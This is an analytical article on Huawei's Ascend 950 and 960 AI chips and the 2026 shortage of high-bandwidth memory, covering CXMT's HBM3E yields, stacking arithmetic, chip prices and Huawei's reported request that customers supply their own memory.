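Xu promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. The Ascend 960, planned for the end of 2027, would also have twice the memory and memory bandwidth of the 950. The Ascend 970 would follow at the end of 2028, and Huawei projects a bandwidth of 14.4 TB/s for it, according to Epoch AI. The largest system Xu announced joins 15,488 Ascend 960s and holds 4,460 TB of memory, or 288 GB per chip. Building one would take about 186,000 24 GB memory stacks.

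Some observers concluded that Huawei had solved its supply problem. Goh and Pan, in *China's Huawei hypes up chip and computing power plans*, quoted an analyst who thought domestic manufacturing capacity was no longer such a big constraint. Later in 2025, Huawei's Korean subsidiary said it would sell AI chips in South Korea in 2026. The Korean press reported that Huawei had brought HBM in-house and no longer needed Samsung or SK Hynix, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 2026 Ascend 950 Sales in South Korea*.

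But "proprietary" describes who designed the memory. Xu did not name a manufacturer, and a company that designs its own HBM still needs someone to make the DRAM dies and stack them. If Huawei had secured enough HBM in 2025, it would have had no reason to ask customers to find their own a year later.

### The 950PR and the 950DT

The two versions of the Ascend 950 share a logic die. Most of the figures below for them come from Xu's speech, while the capacity and bandwidth of HiBL 1.0 come from Wccftech's *Huawei Showcases Its Highly Competitive AI Chip Roadmap*.

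| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 |
| Capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1 million billion | 1 million billion |
| Connection to other chips | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Intended work | Prefill, recommendation systems | Decode, training |
| Planned release | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

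HiBL and HiZQ are Huawei's own labels and do not correspond to any generation of the industry standard, but HiZQ 2.0 falls roughly between HBM3 and HBM3E in bandwidth per stack. Huawei also lists a 96 GB version of the 950DT with the same bandwidth, which Epoch AI notes has room for four stacks of 24 GB each. If the 144 GB version also has four stacks, each must hold 36 GB. Each stack would then supply 1 TB/s in either version, compared with 0.82 TB/s for standard HBM3 and 1.25 TB/s for HBM3E.

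This rules out Huawei's leftover memory from 2024. Those HBM2E stacks each hold 16 GB and deliver less than half the bandwidth the 950DT needs from each position, so Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use them up in the older 910C. The 950DT therefore depends on new memory, either from Chinese factories or from smugglers.

### Is HiBL really HBM?

Xu called HiBL 1.0 a "low-cost HBM" and said it was more cost-effective than HBM3E or HBM4E. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM and thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones and laptops, which is cheaper and has much less bandwidth than HBM.

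Part of the evidence is a picture that supposedly shows an opened 950PR. Two logic dies lie in the middle, with what look like input and output dies on either side. The large modules above and below appear to be memory, but they are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The picture would be strong evidence if genuine, but Epoch AI itself calls it only "purported".

The specifications also suggest that the 950PR's memory may not be HBM. The chip has the same amount of memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, which would be strange for a newer generation of HBM. Other kinds of memory can reach this speed. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which Epoch AI considers the closest match to the 950PR, gets about 1.6 TB/s from GDDR7, an unstacked type of graphics memory.

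The timing is also consistent with HiBL being LPDDR. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI leaves open the possibility that CXMT designed something between LPDDR and HBM for Huawei, such as a custom DRAM or a hybrid form of HBM. A memory with one maker and one customer doesn't need to follow an industry standard, so the label alone doesn't establish what HiBL is. It is probably not HBM in the usual sense, but confirming that would take a published teardown.

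Xu presented the two versions as a response to customers' needs, since those running prefill or recommendation systems could save money with cheaper memory. The shortage gave Huawei another reason, because each 950PR it sold for prefill required no HBM. It reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026, half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects for the year.

The shared logic die also lets Huawei, in principle, put more of the dies into 950PRs when HBM runs short, as long as customers want that many chips for prefill. Huawei cannot produce more chips that are good at decode this way.

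### CXMT's progress with HBM

Huawei's main domestic hope for those chips was CXMT. Zuhair's *China's CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* relayed a report by the trade newspaper DigiTimes that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned to produce HBM3E by 2027. Analysts then put CXMT three to four years behind the leaders.

CXMT then moved faster than planned. By the start of September 2026, it had begun "risk production" of HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, which cited The Information. Risk production means making a new product on a real manufacturing line before testing is complete, so the maker bears the loss if it fails. The Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, were already testing the memory.

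On 28 October, Reuters cited two anonymous sources who said that CXMT's HBM3E yield, the share that meets specifications, was only 20% to 30%, against around 70% at SK Hynix (recounted in Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). CXMT had sent customers a standard version and an updated one meant to raise the yield, and expected to start limited production within two months. One source thought that the memory would cost more than comparable foreign products.

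According to the same report, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. Four stacks at the standard HBM3 speed would supply 3.3 TB/s, about 18% less than the 4 TB/s that Huawei advertises for the 950DT. In the single-user example of a 70 GB model, the ceiling would fall from 57 tokens a second to 47. "Closer to HBM3" is vague, though, and the stacks may be just fast enough to supply the advertised bandwidth.

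*長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) compares two investment banks' new estimates of CXMT's HBM3E yield. On 5 December, Morgan Stanley wrote that CXMT had begun volume production of HBM3E in November with a yield of about 40%, and aimed for 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. Two days earlier, the Japanese bank Nomura had put the yield after final testing at only about 25%.

Morgan Stanley based its figure on its "checks", presumably conversations with people in the industry. Nomura's estimate fits better with what Reuters had heard five weeks before. But the banks may have measured different things. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short and rather garbled Hungarian summary of the Reuters report, gives a yield of 30% for the front end, where CXMT makes the dies, and 70% for the back end, where it stacks and packages them. Multiplying the two gives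 21%, close to the article's overall figure of 20%. If Morgan Stanley's 40% referred to the front end alone, the same back-end losses would reduce it to 28%, nearly Nomura's number. This is a guess, since Morgan Stanley's published figure does not come with a definition.

Chinese media have compared CXMT favourably with its Korean rivals at the same stage. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, cites a Chinese technology site that mentions reports of yields of only 10% to 20% when Samsung and SK Hynix began making HBM3E in 2024. Morgan Stanley also believes that both started below 40%. In May 2024, however, SK Hynix's head of yield told the Financial Times that the company was close to its target of 80%, according to TrendForce's *SK Hynix Revealed Progress for HBM3e, Achieving Nearly 80% Yield* (2024). Yields can rise quickly in the first months, so both accounts could be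 right. Even so, the 10% to 20% figure is weak evidence that CXMT is ahead of schedule, particularly compared with SK Hynix.

### Why stacking makes yield worse

A stack works only if every layer in it works. Suppose that each of eight layers has a 95% chance of surviving the process, and that failures in different layers are independent:

share of working stacks = 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

So a third of the stacks fail even though the success rate for each layer sounds high. At the same rate, only 54% of 12-layer stacks would work. For 90% of eight-layer stacks to work, a manufacturer would need a success rate of nearly 99% per layer.

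Most of the DRAM dies lost this way are good. At a 5% failure rate, 100 eight-layer stacks, containing 800 dies, have about 40 faults. Those faults ruin 34 stacks, or about 270 dies, because it is uneconomical to take a finished stack apart to save the good ones.

Manufacturers test the dies first and stack only those that pass, so a bad die found at this stage wastes only that die. But grinding the silicon thin, connecting the vias and bonding the layers can each cause new damage after the test. Makers also build in spare memory cells and vias to replace faulty ones, so the actual yield is higher than the formula gives.

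If the Hungarian figures are right, CXMT has more trouble making the dies than stacking them. Seven out of ten dies fail before stacking begins, while a back-end yield of 70% for an eight-layer stack corresponds to about 96% per layer, slightly better than in the example. CXMT reportedly gets a yield of around 80% on ordinary DDR5 memory, but HBM dies are harder to make because they need thousands of vias through the silicon and have to run at higher speeds.

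The number of layers also affects which chips Huawei can sell. With the usual 3 GB dies, a 24 GB stack has eight layers and a 36 GB stack has twelve. CXMT's HBM3E reportedly has eight layers, which would suit the 96 GB version of the 950DT but not the 144 GB version that Xu announced. Epoch AI assumes all 950DTs shipped in 2026 have 96 GB.

### How much CXMT could make

Manufacturers measure capacity in wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut dies. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. It forecasts 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip. Most of the growth in 2026 will therefore not reach finished chips until 2027.

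A rough calculation shows how much yield affects supply. If a wafer holds a round 500 dies of this size, it would make about 62 eight-layer stacks at 100% yield. The table shows how many stacks it would make at different overall yields, and how many 96 GB 950DTs those would supply at four stacks per chip, before any losses in final packaging.

| Overall yield | Working stacks per wafer | 950DTs per wafer |
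|---|---|---|
| 25% (Nomura's estimate for CXMT) | 16 | 4 |
| 40% (Morgan Stanley's estimate for CXMT) | 25 | 6 |
| 70% (SK Hynix, according to Reuters) | 44 | 11 |

Nomura estimates that SK Hynix would get almost three times as much HBM from a wafer as CXMT does. CXMT can therefore increase its output a good deal by raising its yield, without adding wafers.

Morgan Stanley expects CXMT's HBM3E to supply about 800,000 AI chips in 2027. It also expects more than 80% of the AI chips that China ships that year to have no domestic HBM, which implies total shipments of over 4 million. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis wafer numbers. At a yield of 40%, 800,000 chips would need about 11,000 wafers a month with four stacks per chip, or twice that with eight. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start the year at 30,000 wafers a month. Some of those wafers may go into older HBM3, but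 Morgan Stanley probably also assumes a slower expansion.

Stacking capacity could be one reason for caution. CXMT is building a 17.1 billion yuan plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, and has postponed its completion from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year. Until the plant opens, CXMT has to stack its memory elsewhere, and more wafers won't produce more HBM if it cannot stack the dies.

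CXMT also has other uses for the wafers. According to Nomura, its total capacity will reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 280,000 a year earlier, so the 30,000 for HBM would be less than a tenth. The rest goes to ordinary DRAM, which has become very profitable. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) reported a combined profit of 117.2 billion yuan at 12 listed companies in the first half of 2026, most of it earned by CXMT, which went public in July. CXMT would lose a lot of income by moving wafers from DDR5, where its yield is 80%, to HBM, where its yield is 25%. A purely commercial memory maker would be in no hurry to do that, though political pressure or very high HBM prices could make up for the lost income.

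Epoch AI assumes Huawei received 75% of CXMT's HBM output in 2026 and that its share will fall to 65% by 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others make more chips of their own. No published contracts support these percentages. Under these assumptions, Chinese HBM would be enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DTs in 2026.

### XMC and the others

XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, is the other Chinese company in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. It also expects two more memory makers, JHICC and SwaySure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, which is too late to help with the present shortage.

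Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes flash memory using hybrid bonding, a skill that HBM makers want. The technique joins two pieces of silicon by pressing their copper contacts together without solder. According to South Korean media reports that 林 summarises, Samsung and SK Hynix recently licensed YMTC's version for their own flash memory, and the Chinese government has drafted export controls on it.

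### Huawei's design for ISSCC 2027

In November 2026, hybrid bonding also appeared in a new HBM design from Huawei. The International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading chip design conference, listed a Huawei paper on a custom HBM in the draft programme for its February 2027 meeting in San Francisco. The paper's title mentions 64 channels, 4,096 data lines, built-in memory controllers and five wafers bonded together. すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) notes that the HBM4 standard has half as many channels and lines, at 32 and 2,048.

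The new memory's bandwidth depends on the speed of each of its 4,096 lines, which the paper's title does not give. At 8 gigabits per second per line, the memory would carry about 4.1 TB/s, twice the nominal figure for HBM4, but at 2 gigabits per second it would carry about 1 TB/s, no more than a 950DT already needs from each stack. The wide connection may be a way to get adequate bandwidth from slow DRAM. At the same conference, Samsung will present an HBM4E stack that runs at 17 gigabits per second per line, for a total of about 4.4 TB/s. Huawei's memory would need to run at 8.5 gigabits per second per line to match it.

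According to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), the design has twice the "data-pin density" of current products. The title gives the number of lines but not the area they occupy, so it does not establish the density.

The built-in controllers make the memory "custom". A memory controller schedules reads and writes and normally sits on the logic die. Moving it into the stack lets a designer adapt the memory to a particular processor and leaves more of the logic die for arithmetic. Nvidia is working on something similar, according to Epoch AI.

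The hardest part of the design appears to be manufacturing it. Huawei bonds whole wafers and then cuts them into stacks, which allows very dense connections between layers. But Huawei can't select the good dies before stacking, because each die is bonded to whichever dies lie above and below it. If 80% of the dies on each of five wafers work, only 33% (0.8⁵) of the stacks will have five good layers, before counting bonding faults. At 95% per wafer, the share rises to 77%. Spare circuits can make some of the remaining stacks usable, but this method needs much higher wafer yields than those reported for CXMT's HBM3E.

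*华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026) explains that ISSCC accepts only papers with measurements from real silicon. At least one working sample must therefore exist. But a few good stacks from a laboratory are enough for a paper, while volume production requires an acceptable yield at an affordable cost and chip designers who have tested the memory and agreed to use it. The programme does not identify a manufacturer.

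*华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) reports that it is also unclear whether the design is related to HiBL or HiZQ. Huawei has scheduled its talk for 16 February 2027, the same quarter it now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. SK Hynix, which has far more experience with HBM than anyone in China, said in an August 2026 technical article that it expects hybrid bonding to reach large-scale use only with HBM4E or HBM5.

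## The 2026 shortage and the rise in Ascend prices

Chinese factories could supply only part of the HBM that Huawei needed in 2026, and foreign HBM was hard to get even for companies that could buy it legally. In October 2025, SK Hynix was already "virtually sold out" for 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). A year later, the company told investors that it had in effect sold all the DRAM and HBM it would make until 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (권 and 박, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, 2026).

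### Why HBM was short everywhere

Most of the demand comes from companies building AI data centres. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix cited a forecast that the large cloud companies would increase their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027. SK Hynix expects the volume of DRAM sold across the industry to grow by only about 25% that year, because memory makers cannot produce more. Sellers have profited greatly from the shortage. SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter, which was 80% of its revenue, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

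Big customers have reserved much of the future supply. SK Hynix's long-term agreements with 14 of them, including the major cloud companies, cover more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually run for five years, let prices move within an agreed range, and require deposits to make sure the customers buy. The claim to be sold out until 2029 is weaker than it sounds, because it includes orders still under negotiation, and a company negotiating prices has an incentive to emphasize scarcity.

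Still, customers are behaving as if the shortage is real. Some plan to switch from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones, which few chip designers would choose if they could order more memory. SK Hynix explained the switch as a way to build more AI chips from a limited supply. The 96 dies in eight 12-layer stacks are enough for twelve 8-layer stacks, so a designer can fill 50% more stack positions, with less memory in each unless the dies themselves hold more.

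Supply grows slowly because it depends on new factories. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in June 2026 that construction, skilled labour and energy infrastructure limited how fast the industry could expand, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* (2026). SK Hynix warned that more factories do not automatically mean more memory. Products like HBM take more resources to make, and finer manufacturing processes no longer add as many bits per wafer.

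The trade association SEMI told the US government in July that the industry expected to increase its memory capacity by 19% a year, as Deutscher (2026), in *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*, reported. At that rate, capacity doubles in four years:

1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0

If demand stayed at twice the 2026 supply, supply would catch up in 2030. SK Hynix also expects the shortage to last until then. This estimate is rough because SEMI's figure covers all memory and demand is unlikely to stay constant.

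HBM also competes with ordinary memory for the same factories. *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), reports that memory for phones cost five to seven times as much in September 2026 as in early 2025 because manufacturers had shifted production to memory for AI servers. Such prices give big memory makers like CXMT a reason to keep using wafers for ordinary DRAM.

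### Why it hit China harder

Customers with contracts seem to have faced fairly modest price rises in 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix raised their HBM3E prices by about 20% for that year's contracts, according to a TrendForce estimate repeated in razomua.media's *AI reallocates memory — and consumers pay twice*. Chinese chip designers could not sign such contracts because of the US ban. They increasingly turned to the grey market, where HBM typically cost several times what foreign buyers paid, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

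The global shortage also makes smuggling more expensive. A smuggler has to get the stacks from a company that can buy them legally, and that company will want a high price when it could use or resell all of them itself.

Huawei's HBM stockpile from 2024 had protected it from this market for more than a year, but the stockpile was probably running low and did not suit the 950DT. Huawei therefore needed new HBM for its best chip in a year when almost nobody had any to spare.

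### The price rises of September 2026

On 10 September, Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for an Ascend 950DT card (the chip mounted on a board with other components). That was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, depending on the terms of the contract. Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next chip, provisionally called the 690, by 20% to 30%, and two smaller Chinese designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had raised prices by similar amounts.

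Bloomberg reported a larger rise for the 950DT on the same day. Huawei's suggested price had gone up by about 60% in three months, to 250,000 yuan, according to *Huawei aumenta el precio de sus chips de IA más avanzados* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's report by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

The two reports agree on the new price, so they must differ on the old one. Bloomberg's 60% rise to 250,000 yuan implies a price of about 156,000 yuan in June, while Reuters's increases imply between 167,000 and 208,000 yuan in July. Both can be right if Huawei raised its price in steps over the summer. Huawei may also have quoted different prices to customers on different terms.

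Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the figures are quotes for a chip that had not yet gone on sale, so they do not show what anyone paid. Huawei did not respond to Reuters. According to 观察者网, Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had not published any news of a price rise and could not predict future prices. That statement does not explicitly deny that it had given customers higher quotes.

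Reuters attributes the increases to the cost of HBM. Bloomberg puts more weight on demand, judging by *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%* (2026), another summary of its report. The prices of Huawei's older chips suggest that cost is not the whole explanation. The 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, although Huawei probably built most of these chips with memory it had bought in 2024. The 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, rose from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000. Its memory may well have become more expensive along with other DRAM, but that can't explain the 910C's increase.

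The 950DT's price has risen by about 94,000 yuan ($14,000) since June. If the chip has four memory stacks, memory costs alone would explain this only if each stack's price had risen by about $3,500 in three months. That is possible on a black market, but the 910C suggests that Huawei would have charged more anyway, because its customers had few alternatives.

### What the higher price does to value for money

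Before these reports, Epoch AI could find no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000. On that assumption the chip compared well with Nvidia's B300, at least for decode, where memory bandwidth matters most:

bandwidth per dollar = memory bandwidth ÷ price

The B300 has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and costs roughly $40,000, and the 950DT has 4 TB/s. At the earlier prices, both chips provided 0.2 GB/s per dollar. The next table repeats the calculation with the newer prices, converted at the exchange rate Reuters used.

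| Chip and price | Price | Memory bandwidth | GB/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, Epoch AI's estimate | $40,000 | 8 TB/s | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | 4 TB/s | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT, June 2026 (implied by Bloomberg) | $23,300 | 4 TB/s | 0.17 |
| Ascend 950DT, September 2026 | $37,255 | 4 TB/s | 0.11 |
| Ascend 950PR, September 2026 | $11,900 | 1.6 TB/s | 0.13 |
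| Ascend 910C, September 2026 | $16,400 | 3.2 TB/s | 0.20 |

At the September price, a 950DT buyer gets about half as much bandwidth for the money as a B300 buyer. If CXMT's memory runs only at HBM3 speed, the 950DT's bandwidth for the money drops further, to about 0.09. Bloomberg described the new price as equal to that of Nvidia's B200, which has about twice the 950DT's bandwidth.

The 950DT does even worse on arithmetic. A B300 performs 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second. Per dollar, the B300 performed 3.4 times as many at Epoch AI's assumed price, and it now performs 6.3 times as many.

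The older 910C offers nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar as the chip meant to replace it. But buyers cannot simply keep ordering the 910C, because Huawei needs stockpiled memory to make it.

The comparison with Nvidia shows how much more Chinese companies pay than their foreign competitors, but US export controls stop the Chinese companies from buying a B300 at $40,000. They have to weigh the 950DT against other Chinese chips and whatever Nvidia hardware they can get by other means. A company that needs the bandwidth and cannot get it elsewhere may still accept the high price.

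### How Chinese buyers responded

Some large buyers committed to the 950DT anyway. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run models rather than train them, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, including 80,000 with smuggled memory.

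It is unclear what DeepSeek will pay. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), published four days before the reports of the price rise, values the order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip. At 250,000 yuan each, the same chips would cost about $6 billion. The $16,000 estimate is well below even the price implied for June, so it is probably out of date, unless DeepSeek negotiated a very large discount.

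ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, bought more chips from Iluvatar CoreX, its third-largest domestic supplier of AI chips after Huawei and Cambricon. In June, Reuters reported that Iluvatar would deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026. By September the figure was 100,000, and Iluvatar had given up some chips meant for its own use to help reach it. Buying from another supplier doesn't avoid the memory shortage if that supplier also needs HBM. Cambricon's 690 has 196 GB of HBM3, according to a Chinese brokerage cited by 观察者网. That is more memory than the 950DT has.

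Chinese technology companies also ordered more 950PRs than Huawei had expected. *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%* cites a Financial Times report that the 950PR accounted for most of Huawei's AI chip orders in 2026. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At the September price, 320,000 950DTs alone would bring in nearly $12 billion, so Huawei presumably based its forecast on lower prices or later deliveries.

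Huawei gave the leading Chinese technology companies priority, which left smaller customers waiting, according to RT's summary of Bloomberg. 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) reported that Xu admitted in September that production capacity was too tight to meet demand even within China, and that Huawei could not expand abroad for now. Memory is probably not the only cause of the delays. JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend chip took about eight months to finish from the start of its wafer at SMIC, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if Huawei found more HBM, any chips that needed new logic dies would still take most of a year.

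At the same event, Huawei brought the Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027 but cut its largest planned Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts cited by 三立新聞網 said the smaller system suggests limited production capacity and HBM. That is plausible, but Huawei could use just as much memory by selling nearly four times as many of the smaller systems, and it may have cut the size because connecting 15,488 chips is a hard engineering problem.

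The 950DT reached its first data centre roughly on schedule. In mid-November 2026, Huawei and several partners started up a 1-billion-yuan cluster in southern China that sells computing to foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At 250,000 yuan per chip, that budget would pay for at most 4,000 chips, one-fortieth of the number DeepSeek wants.

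## Huawei's request to customers in November 2026

On 2 November 2026, about two weeks before the first Ascend 950DT cluster went into service, The Information reported that Huawei had asked some customers to obtain HBM themselves. It also reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Most of the article is about smuggling.

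### What Huawei reportedly told them

The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with Huawei's supply chain, according to Stan. All of them are anonymous. Two Korean summaries attribute the statement about the 960DT to the people familiar with the supply chain (서, 2026, *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지*; 한, 2026, *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*). Those people may have heard it directly from Huawei or from a customer.

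The summaries differ in their wording. Stan writes "largely", but both Korean articles use phrases closer to "a substantial share", which would also fit a plan to put Korean memory in some 960DTs and Chinese memory in others. Stan and 한 write that Huawei asked customers to find memory, while 서 uses a milder verb, closer to "advised". A customer might have taken the same message as a condition for getting any chips, or as a way to get them sooner.

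The request may also extend beyond the 960DT. All three summaries say Huawei made it to buyers of its AI chips, without tying it to a model. It could therefore include the 950DT, which also needs fast HBM and was already on its way to customers in November. The summaries do not say how many customers Huawei approached or whether any agreed. 서 mentions DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese AI developer, as companies that need HBM, but does not say they received the request.

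Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules. The summaries mention no reply from Huawei. The company also did not respond to Reuters about its prices in September, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

### The Ascend 960DT

Wang Tao, then Huawei's rotating chairman, had announced the 960DT six weeks earlier, on 17 September 2026, at the annual conference in Shanghai. The figures for the 960DT below come from 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, except for the speed of its connection to other chips, which comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

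| | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 960DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | up to 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | up to 9.6 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1 million billion | 2 million billion |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 million billion | 4 million billion |
| Connection to other chips | 2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Planned date | Fourth quarter of 2026 | First quarter of 2027 |

For a single user of the 70 GB model in the earlier example, the extra bandwidth would raise the maximum speed from 57 tokens a second to 137.

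*Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reported that the new date is nine months earlier than Huawei first planned. Customers may not be able to use the 960DT by the first quarter, when it will be "ready" according to 杨's (2026) account of the speech, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*. 李 reports that Huawei will start selling its 4,096-chip Ascend 960 system in the second quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled version in the third. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) puts each version one quarter later.

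None of these accounts gives the number of memory stacks, but eight stacks of HBM3E seem more likely than six of HBM4. With eight stacks, each would have to hold 36 GB and supply 1.2 TB/s, which closely matches the 36 GB capacity and nominal 1.25 TB/s bandwidth of a 12-layer HBM3E stack. With six stacks, each would have to supply 1.6 TB/s, which is too fast for standard HBM3E and would require HBM4. HBM3E is also the type of memory that the smugglers are selling.

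Chinese memory does not yet meet these specifications. CXMT's HBM3E reportedly has eight layers, or 24 GB per stack, and performs more like HBM3. Eight such stacks would give the chip 192 GB of memory and about 6.6 TB/s of bandwidth, each roughly a third less than Huawei announced. The HBM2E left over from the 2024 stockpile is even slower.

The earlier release date probably made the problem worse. CXMT was only starting volume production of HBM3E in late 2026, and the original schedule would have given it another nine months to improve its yield and produce taller stacks. Huawei may have finished the processor before anyone in China could make enough suitable memory for it. This is an inference from the dates, but it would explain why Huawei was talking to customers about Korean HBM despite having a domestic memory programme.

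### What happened to Huawei's own HBM

Xu's 2025 claim that Huawei had its own HBM covered only the Ascend 950, so the November report does not contradict it. Xu did not name the memory for the 960, and 李 describes the 960DT's memory simply as HBM. Unnamed online sources, mentioned by ServerNews in September 2026, expected the chip to use HiZQ, the memory Huawei announced for the 950DT. If the 960DT uses Samsung and SK Hynix memory, Huawei will not have met those expectations, but it will not have broken a public promise.

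Huawei's progress with its own memory in the 950 is also unclear. A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), called the 950 the first Ascend line with memory that Huawei designed itself, but noted that the company had given few details about production. Two months later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM, still without naming a source, and that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

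HiZQ may be a specification that more than one manufacturer can meet. Huawei could then buy stacks from any of them and sell them all under the same name. No published evidence shows that it does this, and a teardown of a 950DT would be the obvious way to check.

The design of the processor also limits which memory Huawei can use. A logic die has a separate connection for every data line of the memory beside it, so the designer must choose the type of stack early. If the 960DT accepts HBM3E from both Samsung and SK Hynix, it must follow the industry standard, with 1,024 lines per stack. CXMT could later supply memory for the same chip if its stacks also follow the standard and are fast enough.

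The custom HBM that Huawei will present at the ISSCC conference in February 2027 would not fit in the same position, because it has four times as many lines. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) presented this design as a sign of how far China's AI hardware has come. But if the November report is correct, Huawei probably designed it for a later chip, and it will not help anyone who wants a 960DT in early 2027.

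### What it means for a customer to supply the memory

Manufacturers call this consignment. The customer buys a part and hands it to the factory that will build it into the product. This is common in electronics, and AI chip designers often do it with HBM, which they buy from the memory maker and have delivered to a packaging plant. Huawei's request is unusual because the buyer of the finished chip would have to supply the HBM, although it neither designed the chip nor runs the plant.

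The published accounts do not describe any contracts, so the details have to be inferred from how AI chips are made. The customer would need to find stacks of the right generation, capacity and speed, and get them to the packaging plant before assembly. The plant would test the stacks, bond them beside the logic dies and then test the whole package. A customer with seven stacks for an eight-stack chip would have to wait for the eighth. Huawei would also have to either keep each customer's memory separate or pool it. Pooling would be simpler, but one customer's bad stacks could end up in another customer's chips.

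A Chinese company has few sources of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since the ban rules out Samsung and SK Hynix. It could try to buy from CXMT or use any HBM it had stored since before the ban, but neither would give it a 960DT with the announced performance. To get that performance, it would have to use smuggled memory, whether or not Huawei mentioned smuggling.

#### Price and defects

The customer would also take on the risk that prices change. Black-market HBM reportedly became several times more expensive within a year, and its price could fall just as quickly if CXMT's output grows or a large customer cancels an order elsewhere. A company that bought memory in November 2026 for chips due the following summer would bear the loss if prices fell in the meantime. When Huawei buys the memory, it carries this risk itself, though it may later pass the cost on to customers by raising its prices.

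Defects could be even more expensive. A stack that someone has heated and pried off another package may have cracks that show up only after weeks of use, and Samsung and SK Hynix have no reason to honour a warranty on it. Suppose that 98% of the stacks a customer buys survive assembly and work properly. The chance that all eight stacks in a chip work is then:

0.98⁸ ≈ 85%

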